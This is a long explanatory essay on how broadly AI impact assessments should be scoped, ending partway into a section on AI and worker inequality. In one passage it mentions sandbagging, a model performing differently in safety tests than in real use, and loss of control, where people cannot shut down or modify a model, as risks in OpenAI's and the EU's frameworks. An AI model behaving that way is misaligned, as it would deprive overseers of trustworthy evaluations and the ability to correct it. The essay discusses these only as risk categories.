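Slattery and colleagues classify each risk both ways, but the cause can be hard to identify. In the retailer's case, the assistant did the beginners' work, but managers decided to hire fewer beginners. Slattery and colleagues placed 21% of the risks they coded in a third group, where the source was unclear or involved both humans and AI. They also coded 62% of the risks as arising after deployment and 13% as arising before it. These percentages reflect how often the frameworks described each kind of risk and don't measure where harm is most likely to start.

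Another choice is whether to look at effects on individuals or on society. Shelby and colleagues cite research in which speech recognition systems got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A speaker who has to repeat words or talk differently experiences a quality-of-service harm. If an employer uses the software to process video applications, the speaker could miss out on a job, which is an allocative harm. If many employers do so, the gap in employment between Black and white workers could widen. An evaluator would need error rates to measure the first effect, hiring records for the second and employment statistics for the third.

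Effects on society are easy to miss if assessors wait for complaints. Shelby and colleagues note that social system harms don't necessarily come from a single incident, so a database of incidents is a poor way to find them. The retailer, for instance, didn't advertise the jobs it would otherwise have given to beginners, so there are no rejected applicants to interview.

Most of these schemes list only harms, but some also mention benefits. In their section on the labour market, Solaiman and colleagues suggest measuring how much people earn per minute with and without a language model, which could show either a gain or a loss. They also mention that automation could lower prices and raise employment. Weidinger and colleagues consider benefits mainly when some people don't get them. Slattery and colleagues collected only risks, so their database can't show whether AI does more good than harm.

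The retailer could not use an assessment limited to harms to decide whether the assistant was worth having. But if an assessor adds up benefits and harms, small gains for many customers could appear to outweigh a serious violation of one person's privacy. The assessor can avoid this by reporting benefits and harms separately and stating who experiences each.

The last choice is between breadth and neatness. Slattery and colleagues observed that many taxonomies are broad but have overlapping categories, while others stay compact by leaving things out. A broad list reduces the chance of missing something, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will measure what is on it. Weidinger and colleagues looked for evaluations of generative AI published up to October 2023 and found 83 for representation harms, but few for socioeconomic and environmental harms. Even the 83 were narrow, and 17% of them dealt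 with bias about gender and occupation, treating gender as binary. Slattery and colleagues, by contrast, found socioeconomic and environmental harms in more than 75% of the frameworks they reviewed. The two counts cover different periods and kinds of document, but they suggest that researchers find these harms much easier to name than to test for.

A long list can also discourage people from looking beyond it, a risk Shelby and colleagues acknowledge in their own taxonomy. They add that the literature they reviewed reflects mainly Eurocentric views and leaves out the work of community campaigners, which is relevant to who should set the categories.

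### Overlapping categories

Categories of impact can overlap, which could make an assessment unreliable, because two assessors might file the same effect under different headings or one assessor might count it twice. Solaiman and colleagues say that their high-level categories overlap but still help to reveal gaps between the evaluation of technical systems and the contexts in which people use them. Bengio and colleagues describe their categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and use them to examine different ways that harm can arise. Slattery and colleagues allow a risk to belong to more than one domain.

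Shelby and colleagues argue that people often experience several harms at once, so strict boundaries between categories would misrepresent what happens to them. They found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles they reviewed. They advise practitioners to consider a single case under several categories instead of searching for the one correct category.

This is a good answer if the categories serve as a checklist, since an assessor who finds the missing trainee posts under both labour and inequality loses little time. It is less convincing if the categories are used to count or rank harms, because the same posts would count as two harms. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would classify a new risk as they do. They also acknowledge that having two people code every risk independently would have reduced the chance of error.

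The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, also uses the repository's risk categories to sort reported incidents and government policies. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) maps more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks. If a category is too broad or overlaps with another, the problem carries over into the statistics on incidents and policies.

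Expert surveys can have the same difficulty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, treats power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits as a single risk. One comment on this risk was about a growing divide between the Global North and countries with fewer resources. In another, the commenter predicted that concentrated wealth would raise the price of physical assets and shut out poorer buyers, as in their view had happened with housing. A single rating can't show which outcome an expert had in mind, and a government would respond to each differently.

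An assessor who needs to count effects can record each one once and label it with every category that applies. The missing trainee posts would then appear in a search for either labour or inequality but count only once in the total.

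## The case for a narrower scope

Most people who want a narrower scope accept that AI can affect jobs, power supplies and users' habits. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a risk framework for public digital services in India, excludes labour-market disruption, cognitive atrophy and digital addiction, yet ranks them among "the most existential threats posed by AI". Supporters of a narrower scope argue that developers should assess what they can fix, that limited effort should go to the gravest harms, and that other institutions have better tools for the rest.

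### What a new version could fix

Aggarwal and colleagues define an AI safety risk as a hazard from a design flaw that makes a system depart from its intended function. For people without technical training, they offer the rule of thumb that a risk counts if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. Bias from an unrepresentative training set counts, because the developer can retrain the model. A malicious deepfake also counts, since better safeguards could have stopped the user from making it. A system failure does not count if it happens because someone destroyed the building that houses the system, and neither does harm from an autonomous weapon that hits its intended target.

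On this view, an assessment should identify changes that developers can make. If a lending model rejects applicants from some castes more often than equally creditworthy applicants from others, its developer can change the data and retest the model. Aggarwal and colleagues describe the wider social risks as ill-defined and say that technical changes alone cannot solve them. A developer asked to assess such risks might never know when the work was finished.

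The rule excludes less than Aggarwal and colleagues suppose. The test is whether a new version could *reduce* a risk, but they exclude addiction and job losses because new versions alone could not *solve* them. Few harms would pass that stricter test. Retraining a lending model doesn't end caste discrimination in lending, for example. Several of the excluded risks pass the looser test. A new version of a tutoring assistant could prompt pupils to attempt a problem before it shows the answer, which might protect their skills. A new tokenizer could make answers in Bengali cheaper, so the rule includes that risk, but the definition excludes it because the present tokenizer works as intended.

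Developers can also act without changing a model, by setting prices, choosing when to release a product and deciding where to rent computing power. The missing trainee posts at the retailer are still mostly beyond a vendor's control, because a new version could pass simple calls to trainees only if the retailer kept hiring them. The argument still supports a useful requirement that assessors name someone, not necessarily the developer, who could act on each finding.

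### Severe harms first

Companies have a limited number of skilled testers, and a single biological attack could kill thousands of people. The argument from priority is that developers should therefore concentrate on harms that are severe and have a clear path from the model to the damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding which capabilities need special safeguards, explicitly takes this approach. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms.

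For each covered release, OpenAI measures the capabilities it calls "tracked categories". A capability qualifies only if its risk meets five criteria. The last column of the table applies these criteria to a fall in trainee hiring, assuming that employers across a large economy act like the retailer.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Fewer trainee posts |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm | Arguably met, since AI can do the tasks on which beginners learn |
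| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for harm | Doubtful, since a test of answers can't show whom employers will hire |
| Severe | A plausible route to harm above the threshold | Possible, if lost earnings count as economic damage |
| Net new | An outcome that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce at the same scale or cost | Disputable, since older software also replaced clerical work |
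| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Probably not met, since the effect builds up slowly and governments can respond |

Three categories qualified under the 2025 version: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also named five "research categories" that did not yet qualify but deserved study. They include nuclear and radiological threats and *sandbagging*, where a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. None of the five concerns jobs, inequality or energy.

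A short list can lead a company to act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the highest risk level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of this evidence and partly because of a separate security incident. It also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security, not social effects.

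The best reply to the argument from priority is that these criteria favour sudden, easily tested harms over others that may be just as large. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be severe, and might be irreversible once governments no longer needed their citizens' work. It could therefore meet the last criterion despite being slow, but it would still be hard to include because no test of a model's abilities closely tracks it. OpenAI could address this by adding a research category for slow harms, which would commit it to working on better measures without treating the danger as established.

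A short list also hasn't ensured that companies manage the listed risks well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so a severe harm missing from the original list could easily stay off it. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has written down.

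Someone who favours a narrow scope could instead argue that companies with weak plans for three or four dangers shouldn't take on twenty. That is a fair argument against requiring a full assessment of every social effect, but a weaker one against a modest search for harms that nobody has listed, which would take much less work.

### Leaving wages and power lines to other institutions

If an assessor finds that AI has raised companies' profits and lowered beginners' wages, a government can tax the profits and pay for training without knowing which model was responsible. Labour law can bind all employers, and an energy regulator can set the terms on which a data centre connects to the grid, whatever the centre is used for. A test of one model covers only that model, and the model's developer has no authority to redistribute income. Those who argue for a narrower scope on these grounds conclude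 that inequality and electricity demand should be left to the institutions that already have these powers.

OpenAI used a similar argument when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. It wrote that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI content. It also said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, so its decision rested on the severity of the harm as well as on where the problem is best addressed. It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) lists the transition for workers and energy supply under separate headings from the safety of its most advanced models.

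But an institution with the power to act may lack the information it needs. A regulator can read a data centre's electricity meter, but can't tell from it how much power went to AI, which models used it or how much future models will need. Developers and cloud companies hold those figures. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider version of this problem: cloud providers, developers and the platforms that host models share little information, which makes it hard to judge which risks matter most, especially for effects on society. The energy regulator may be the right body to decide who pays for a new power line and still need the developer's forecast to decide well. The argument from fit therefore supports leaving the judgement to the regulator, but it doesn't justify excusing the developer from reporting.

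The case for a narrower scope also assumes that capable institutions exist. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that India has a very large informal sector, where many people work without a formal employment contract, and that many of its public agencies have little capacity. Labour law is a weak substitute for assessment if it doesn't reach the workers concerned. A small country's energy regulator may have no power to demand figures from a developer based abroad.

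### Where companies and the EU draw the line

Bengio and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers and found that the frameworks tend to focus on a subset of risk domains. Eleven of the 12 cover biological or chemical weapons. None of the risks compared is about employment, electricity or inequality between countries. Bengio and colleagues cite unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without the subject's consent as examples of risks that get less emphasis.

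The arguments for a narrow scope don't all lead to the same scope. Those images belong in an assessment under the rule that Aggarwal and colleagues propose, because a new version of an image generator could refuse to make them, but they fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company may deal with them under another policy, but someone who read only its framework for severe risks wouldn't know whether it does.

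Some companies' frameworks are broader. The chip maker NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, includes discriminatory results from ordinary use. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, both frameworks emphasise risks in particular domains and don't focus solely on catastrophe. But a broad framework does not guarantee firm commitments, as Cohere's 8% was the lowest score that Stelling and colleagues gave.

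The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice starts from a much wider set of concerns. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the chapter with company frameworks and describes two ways in which signatories must identify risks, one of which is to compile their own list, using information from outside the model as well as its capabilities, and analyse the nature and source of each risk. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch responsible AI organisation ALLAI, explains that this list draws on five broad types of risk: those to public health, public security, people's safety, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. Examples include major accidents and harm to democratic processes.

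The other way is to consider four risks that the Code names:

- cyber offence, such as making large attacks easier
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- harmful manipulation, including interference in elections
- loss of control, where people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

Effects on work or the environment could in principle enter through the five broad types of risk. The Code's objectives, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include a high level of protection for fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. But the AI Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which is a barrier to including these effects. In a statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the independent experts who led the drafting say they want the European Commission to state clearly that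 the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They say they wrote the chapter with only about 5 to 15 companies in mind, and they worry that the Act's threshold, based on training computation, will soon cover hundreds of models.

An effect can be large without being specific to the most capable models. The retailer's assistant answers routine questions, and an older model might answer them well enough to replace the same trainees. An inefficient older model could also use more electricity than a new one. Even if these effects reach many people, they do not fit easily into an assessment of frontier risks. The chapter also notes that other EU laws complement it, which is a legal version of the same argument about fit.

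OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of how the company meets the Code and a similar Californian law, covers only the four named risks. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, but a gradual fall in hiring would not meet it because the losses would not occur in a single incident.

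The same document shows that law can widen a company's scope. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, but this document includes it again as harmful manipulation. Its inclusion commits OpenAI to working on the risk but did not provide a way to measure it. The company estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

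### The American instruction to remove topics

Governments differ on which risks to name. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a Chinese classification that includes cognitive and ethical risks from AI's applications. The US government has moved to remove some social topics from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

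In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" and climate change, and presented this as part of protecting free speech. NIST has since acknowledged the instruction in a posted notice and said that it is working on a revised version. The 2023 text remains online.

This way of narrowing the scope differs from the others because it removes topics regardless of who can fix a problem, how severe it is or which institution should handle it. For instance, a developer can often improve a model that works badly for one group of users, so the argument from remediability would keep that problem in scope. A defender of the instruction could answer that federal guidance shouldn't take sides on contested political questions or encourage companies to suppress lawful speech. That is a reasonable worry about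 misinformation in particular, since people disagree about what the word covers. It is a weaker reason to stop measuring, because an assessor can report error rates for different groups, the share of readers who come to believe a false statement, or the emissions from a data centre without using any of the disputed terms.

The instruction doesn't mention jobs, water or electricity prices, so the revised framework could still cover them. Companies can also still assess the topics that NIST removes, though fewer probably will if the framework no longer includes them.

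### Counting only harms

Even a broad assessment can't show whether a system is worth keeping if it counts only harms. For example, in a state where 100,000 households are entitled to food rations, clerks might have missed 8,000 of them, while the AI system that replaced the clerks misses 3,000. An assessment that counted only harms would report that 3,000 households were wrongly left without food. If the state responded by going back to the clerks, 5,000 more households would go without.

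Aggarwal and colleagues try to avoid this by treating a missed opportunity as a risk. They want assessors of public services to ask whether a system achieves its public purpose as well as whether it does damage. This can make an assessment stricter. In one of their examples, an AI tool helps large farms but not smallholders, who have poor internet connections. They count that as a failure of the tool's purpose, even though the smallholders might be no worse off than before.

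A net figure can still hide the people who are harmed. If the clerks would have given rations to 1,000 of the 3,000 households that the AI system missed, the change has helped 6,000 households and harmed 1,000. The net gain of 5,000 doesn't help the families that lost their food. Assessors also don't always need a net figure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions the cures that biological capabilities might bring, but the company doesn't subtract them from the danger of a weapon before deciding whether a model needs safeguards.

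An assessor should choose what to count based on the decision at hand. To design an appeals process, the state needs to find the 1,000 households that lost their rations. To decide whether to keep the system, it also needs to know how many households the clerks would have missed without it.

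## The case that impact assessment is not enough

Some critics think impact assessments usually leave the system they examine unchanged, however many subjects they cover. A state could count every household that lost its rations, publish the figure and keep the system as it is. They see the main problem as who decides: companies and agencies choose what to build and use, while the people who live with the results have little say. One of these critics, the AI Now Institute, proposed impact assessments for public agencies in 2018 but has since warned that audits of AI systems could entrench the technology industry's power and distract from structural remedies.

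### Harms and the measures that stand in for them

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) compare proposed impact assessments for AI with older kinds. They distinguish a harm, which people suffer, from an *impact*, which is a measure that institutions agree to use in its place. For example, an environmental assessor estimates how much pollution a project will add to a river, but doesn't measure the illness and spoiled crops that people downstream care about. Relying on such measures can leave serious harms unaddressed. Regulators once permitted levels of lead exposure that researchers later linked to cognitive and behavioural problems in children.

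Metcalf and colleagues call impacts "constructed", meaning that somebody has to choose how to measure them. Watkins, Moss and colleagues, in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, describe this as an ethical choice, because it puts some communities' concerns ahead of others'. Suppose the retailer with the chat assistant measures the effect on jobs by counting redundancies. It correctly finds none, but the count leaves out the beginners it never hired. Adding more subjects to the assessment wouldn't fix this, because the assessment already covers jobs.

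In 2018 Facebook worked with a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. Critics had accused the company of playing a key part in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants followed the standard guidelines and grouped their findings by human right. Under the right to security, they wrote that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts used to incite violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants mentioned genocide only twice, once about action Facebook had taken and once about help it could give victims. They did not mention the refugee crisis. Although the assessment described the harm poorly, it apparently still helped to change what Facebook did. The company removed pages and accounts linked to the Myanmar military, including those of its commander-in-chief, and Metcalf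 and colleagues attribute this to public pressure and the assessment together.

It is also hard to know when an assessment is complete. Checking whether the assessor found all the harms requires a fuller list of harms, and getting that list means doing another assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this the *assessor's regress*. They think it ends only when regulators, companies, independent investigators and affected communities agree that the assessor has looked widely enough, since none of them knows enough alone. The problem is as much a reason to improve assessment as a reason to doubt it. Agreement could also be hard to reach, because a company that saves money by not hiring trainees may never agree with a union about whether the missing posts are a harm.

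The word "impact" is also used politically. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) describe how the focus of the international AI summits moved from safety to "action" and then, in India in 2026, to "impact". In *Beyond Impact Lingo*, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) argue that phrases such as "AI for Good" evoke the public interest but serve to justify the industry's existing plans. They are criticising slogans, and a careful assessor could agree with them.

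### When a company judges itself

Metcalf and colleagues argue that accountability requires a *forum*, a body that can question an account of a system and demand changes to it. In US environmental assessment, the agency that judges a project is separate from its developer. In a human rights assessment, the company commissions the study and decides which findings to act on, so it acts as its own forum. Supporters of these assessments reply that the public can act as a second forum by boycotting or criticising the company. However, this works only if the public sees the findings, which companies usually keep private.

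Selbst (2021), a law professor, explains in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* how self-assessment can become a formality without anyone acting in bad faith. A regulator who knows less about the technology than the company does has to write flexible rules, which the company's staff then interpret in terms they already use, such as cost, reputation and the risk of being sued. Selbst draws on research by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that US employers responded to anti-discrimination laws by setting up human resources offices, appointing diversity officers and running training. Judges came to accept these structures as evidence that an employer was obeying the law, even where the workplace was no more equal. An assessment of an AI system could protect a company in the same way. Hiring an outside assessor might not solve the problem, because the assessor would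 depend on the industry for its next contract.

Most of this evidence comes from employment and privacy law, so applying it to AI assessments is partly a prediction. Selbst also gives reasons to expect exceptions. Some pulp mills spent heavily on reducing smells even though no law required it. Managers may care about a problem for its own sake, and companies copy respected competitors, which can spread good practice as well as bad.

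*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from past disasters. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for a model's performance.) Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in the cold was dangerous. They lacked the authority to stop the launch, and their warnings did not prevail against pressure at NASA and its contractor. Kroll and colleagues think documents about an AI system can help people manage risk if people use them to make decisions. Otherwise the documents may become what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals". A company can even hide a hazard under a mass of irrelevant paperwork.

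Kroll and colleagues also object to asking AI developers to settle questions about AI's effects on society. They call this a dispute over *jurisdiction*, meaning who has the authority to answer. Knowing how to build a model doesn't qualify someone to judge its effect on policing or wages. They compare today's developers with the carmaker Henry Ford and the New York planner Robert Moses, who used their technical authority to claim control over the social consequences of what they built. Narrow technical answers stay popular partly because they are easier to score.

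Kroll and colleagues make a persuasive case for giving specialists in safety and sociotechnical systems more influence, but they say less about power. A sociologist would probably notice the retailer's missing trainees sooner than an engineer would, but the trainees would have no more control over the sociologist's decision than over the engineer's.

### From being consulted to being able to refuse

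Consultation is the usual way to give affected people a voice. In a 2025 study cited by Kroll and colleagues, Kallina and colleagues found that US AI companies mostly consulted people to identify commercially important concerns, usually started late in development and rarely included people who are affected by a product but don't use it. By contrast, members of Wikipedia's community tested early models for its machine-learning project ORES, adjusted their settings and relabelled the training data, which resolved many errors and biases. But Wikipedia's volunteers already run much of the site, whereas a data centre's neighbours have no role in running the company that owns it.

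Selbst points out that a single chance to comment favours groups with lawyers and technical advisers, and that repeated consultation wears communities out, especially if nothing changes. He concludes that affected communities need to be heard and eventually to have some control.

In the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and West (2025) argue that people should ask whether the unaccountable power of companies such as OpenAI is good for society, rather than whether a particular system is good or bad. In many cases, they say, powerful organisations use AI on people who have "no opportunity to opt out or seek remedy". They want laws that forbid the most harmful uses and stop the industry "grading its own homework". They see worker organising as the clearest way forward, because unions have shown that they can influence how employers use technology.

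Brennan and colleagues overstate their case when they write that AI consistently makes ordinary people's lives worse, since people also gain from it, as the retailer's customers do. Their argument about power doesn't depend on that claim, because someone can benefit from a system and still object to having no say in it.

Some people are already refusing AI. The DAIR Institute, a research group that studies AI independently of the large companies, helped to launch the AI Resist List, which collects examples from around the world. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the list's creators believe that community needs should come before the aims of a few companies in guiding AI's future. One example comes from Quilicura, a working-class municipality near Santiago in Chile. Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI* describes how residents there ran a website that looked like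 a chatbot but sent each question to a person. In 12 hours they answered 25,000 prompts from 68 countries. They wanted users to think about what they give up by relying on AI, and about its harm to communities and the Maipo River basin. The project drew attention to the problem but gave the residents no power over a data centre.

Americans who oppose data centres have had more direct success. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of projects. Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* reports a count by Data Center Watch, which also found opposition groups in 49 states. Delayed projects may still be built, but residents can influence them because data centres need land and permits.

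It is harder to see who could refuse on behalf of the retailer's missing trainees, since there are no rejected applicants to object. A union could bargain for a minimum number of trainee posts, but its current members might prefer higher pay. Refusal can also move a harm elsewhere or prevent a benefit. If one town rejects a data centre, the company may build it in a town that is less well organised. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, quoted by Gizmodo, Elias Wachtel argues that most complaints exaggerate the costs of data centres and that saying no "isn't always good policy".

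### What people notice

People can refuse only what they know about. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, April 2026) reports a survey of 960 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific. The researchers wrote 24 short scenarios about an invented chatbot, Waso, most of them set in everyday life. Each scenario illustrated at least one of 12 *failure modes*, or recurring ways generative AI goes wrong. In one, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for a nut-free recipe, and Waso suggests one with a cereal that contains nuts. In another, someone asks for fun places to visit and gets an address with a real person's name and contact details. Eight specialists in responsible AI checked which failures the scenarios showed. The researchers then assigned participants to scenarios at random and asked which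 failures and risks they recognised and who should deal with them.

Participants named a wide range of risks. Most knew about failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but they were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, when a developer chooses how to collect data or release a model. Many thought users and the public should help address the risks, along with governments and companies. Users can check a chatbot's output, such as a recipe, but they can do little about data collection they haven't noticed.

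The survey leaves out the kind of effect that people are probably least able to see. Li and colleagues excluded the resources that AI consumes because this problem doesn't usually show up in a single conversation. That was sensible for a study built on scenarios, but the results therefore don't show whether people recognise the load on power and water. The exclusion also illustrates Metcalf and colleagues' point about measures, since the method determined which problems the researchers could ask about.

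The findings complicate the case for giving affected people more control. People who live with a system know things about it that its developer doesn't, but they may not know where a problem began. A resident who wants to oppose a data centre, or a union that wants to bargain over an AI assistant, needs facts that the company holds.

### How to tell whether an assessment mattered

Solaiman and colleagues agree with part of the criticism, since they accept that no evaluation can justify violating people's rights. A government that wants to ban a use of AI that violates rights therefore needn't wait for an assessment. Most of the retailer's effects, such as a higher electricity bill or fewer trainee posts, do need to be assessed, because whether to accept them depends on how large they are and who bears them.

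Even a weak assessment can produce evidence that others can use. Metcalf and colleagues note that under a bill proposed in the US Congress in 2019, companies could have kept their assessments private, but people suing them could still have obtained the documents. A union could use hiring figures from an assessment in pay talks. Selbst argues that if enough companies do assessments well, regulators can learn which design choices cause which problems. To prevent superficial compliance, he proposes that the law set minimum standards for results and define which harms count. But companies may then do only the minimum and treat the regulator as an opponent.

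An assessment that only legitimises a decision can look much like one that changes it, so a reader needs evidence from outside the report, starting with dates. If the retailer signed a five-year contract before the assessor began, the assessment probably had little influence on the purchase. Changes to the plan are harder to interpret. A company that expects scrutiny may drop its worst ideas before the assessment starts, so a useful process appears to change nothing. Another may add features it plans to give up later, which makes the assessment appear more effective than it was. Dated records of what managers intended at each stage would help to distinguish these cases.

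Comparing assessed systems with unassessed ones is better still. *Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru, showed that commercial face-analysis systems made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini later compared the systems in that audit with similar ones it had not covered. As Metcalf and colleagues report, the audited systems were significantly less biased. The auditors had no authority over the companies, so publicity can sometimes substitute for a formal forum. The comparison shows that companies reduced the errors the auditors measured, but it does not show that police or employers who used the systems treated people more fairly.

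A company can also commit in advance to stop if a measure crosses a set limit. Kroll and colleagues describe how engineers who keep large websites running agree with managers on an *error budget*, a limit on how much a service may fail. If the service exceeds the limit, new features have to wait. Managers can usually overrule this, but they have to go through a formal review. The retailer could similarly agree to stop expanding its assistant if it hired fewer than, say, 40 trainees in a year. If it hired 25 and expanded the assistant anyway without giving a reason, the assessment would have made no difference to that decision. If it stopped, the assessor would still need to check the next year's hiring, because pausing the expansion might not bring the trainee posts back.

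## Does generative AI widen the gap between workers?

The retailer's AI assistant might help new call-centre staff perform almost as well as veterans, and the retailer might respond by hiring fewer new staff. That would narrow the performance gap among staff but widen the income gap between people who got a job and people who didn't. Researchers have found signs of both effects, though they disagree about how much of the slowdown in hiring AI has caused.

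### How AI can change jobs and pay

Economists often analyse automation with a *task model*, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A call-centre agent looks up orders, explains the returns policy, calms angry customers and trains new colleagues. A technology rarely does the whole bundle, so its effect on the agent depends on which tasks remain, how much they are worth and how many other people could do them. Generative AI can affect workers in at least five ways:

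- It takes over tasks. If the assistant looks up orders, the retailer needs fewer hours of human work for that.
- It makes people more productive at the tasks they keep. The retailer can then employ fewer agents or handle more customers.
- It creates tasks, such as checking the assistant's answers.
- It spreads expert knowledge, for example by suggesting to a beginner what an experienced agent would say.
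- It moves income from wages to the owners of capital, meaning software, machines and other assets that firms use in production.

Generative AI has already created new tasks for some workers in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2024 in 11 occupations with high exposure to AI, including customer support, teaching and law. About 8% of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote AI had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, compared with about 17% of those whose employers had their own AI initiatives. These tasks included drafting, reviewing AI output and writing rules for using AI.

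AI can have opposing effects on inequality. Some people expect it to reduce inequality because it mainly disrupts well-paid jobs, while others expect it to increase inequality. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) uses household data and a task model to show that the two predictions are based on different channels. In the model in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), productivity depends heavily on tasks that too few people can do, while wage inequality depends on how many workers are concentrated in a narrow set of tasks. A better tool can therefore raise productivity whether inequality rises or falls.

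### Experiments in which beginners caught up

The best-known evidence comes from a study of 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the firm's best workers, and suggested questions and explanations to the agents. Agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The increase was roughly 30 to 34% for novices and less skilled agents, while the rate hardly changed for the most experienced. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) reports that agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

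People in one occupation tend to have similar schooling, so a study of a single call centre can't show whether AI helps people with less education catch up. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested this outside any firm, with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 whom they recruited in Argentina in late 2025. The lower-education group had finished high school but completed less than half of a further degree, and the higher-education group had completed more than half. Each participant read an email from a fictional boss, worked through several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly chose who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

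Scores are given in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary within a group. Without AI, the higher-education group scored 0.548 standard deviations above the lower-education group. AI raised the lower group's score by 1.242 and the higher group's by 0.834, which cut the gap to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size. People with less education who used an AI assistant therefore scored clearly higher than people with more education who worked without one.

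All participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Lower-education participants who had used the assistant earlier scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they had learned something from the assisted work. They still trailed the higher-education participants by 0.200 standard deviations. Heavy users of the assistant did much better on these questions only if they had also put sustained effort into the task. The questions came straight after the task, so they don't show whether the benefit lasted.

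### A debating competition in which the gap grew

*When GenAI Increases Inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2026) found the opposite pattern among university debaters. The study appeared in *Management Science* in November 2026, but the debates took place in March and April 2023. According to a working paper with the same title (Roldán-Monés, 2024), 142 undergraduates debated one-on-one about economic policy. The first round, held without AI, measured each student's starting ability. A random half then got 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and could use it to prepare for the later rounds. Three expert judges, who knew nothing about the experiment, scored a recording of each debate.

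On average, students with ChatGPT scored 2.2% higher than those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Among students in the top half after the first round, the difference was 5.2%, or 0.47 standard deviations. In the bottom half, ChatGPT made no difference to the total score. It helped weaker students present their case more clearly, but not tell good material from bad.

This evidence is much weaker than that from the customer-support study. Each half of the ability range contained only about 70 students, fewer than half of participants had used ChatGPT before, and the model is now more than three years old. A current model might give weaker debaters material they could use without much selection, though it still couldn't answer an opponent for them.

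### Why the gap shrinks in some tasks and grows in others

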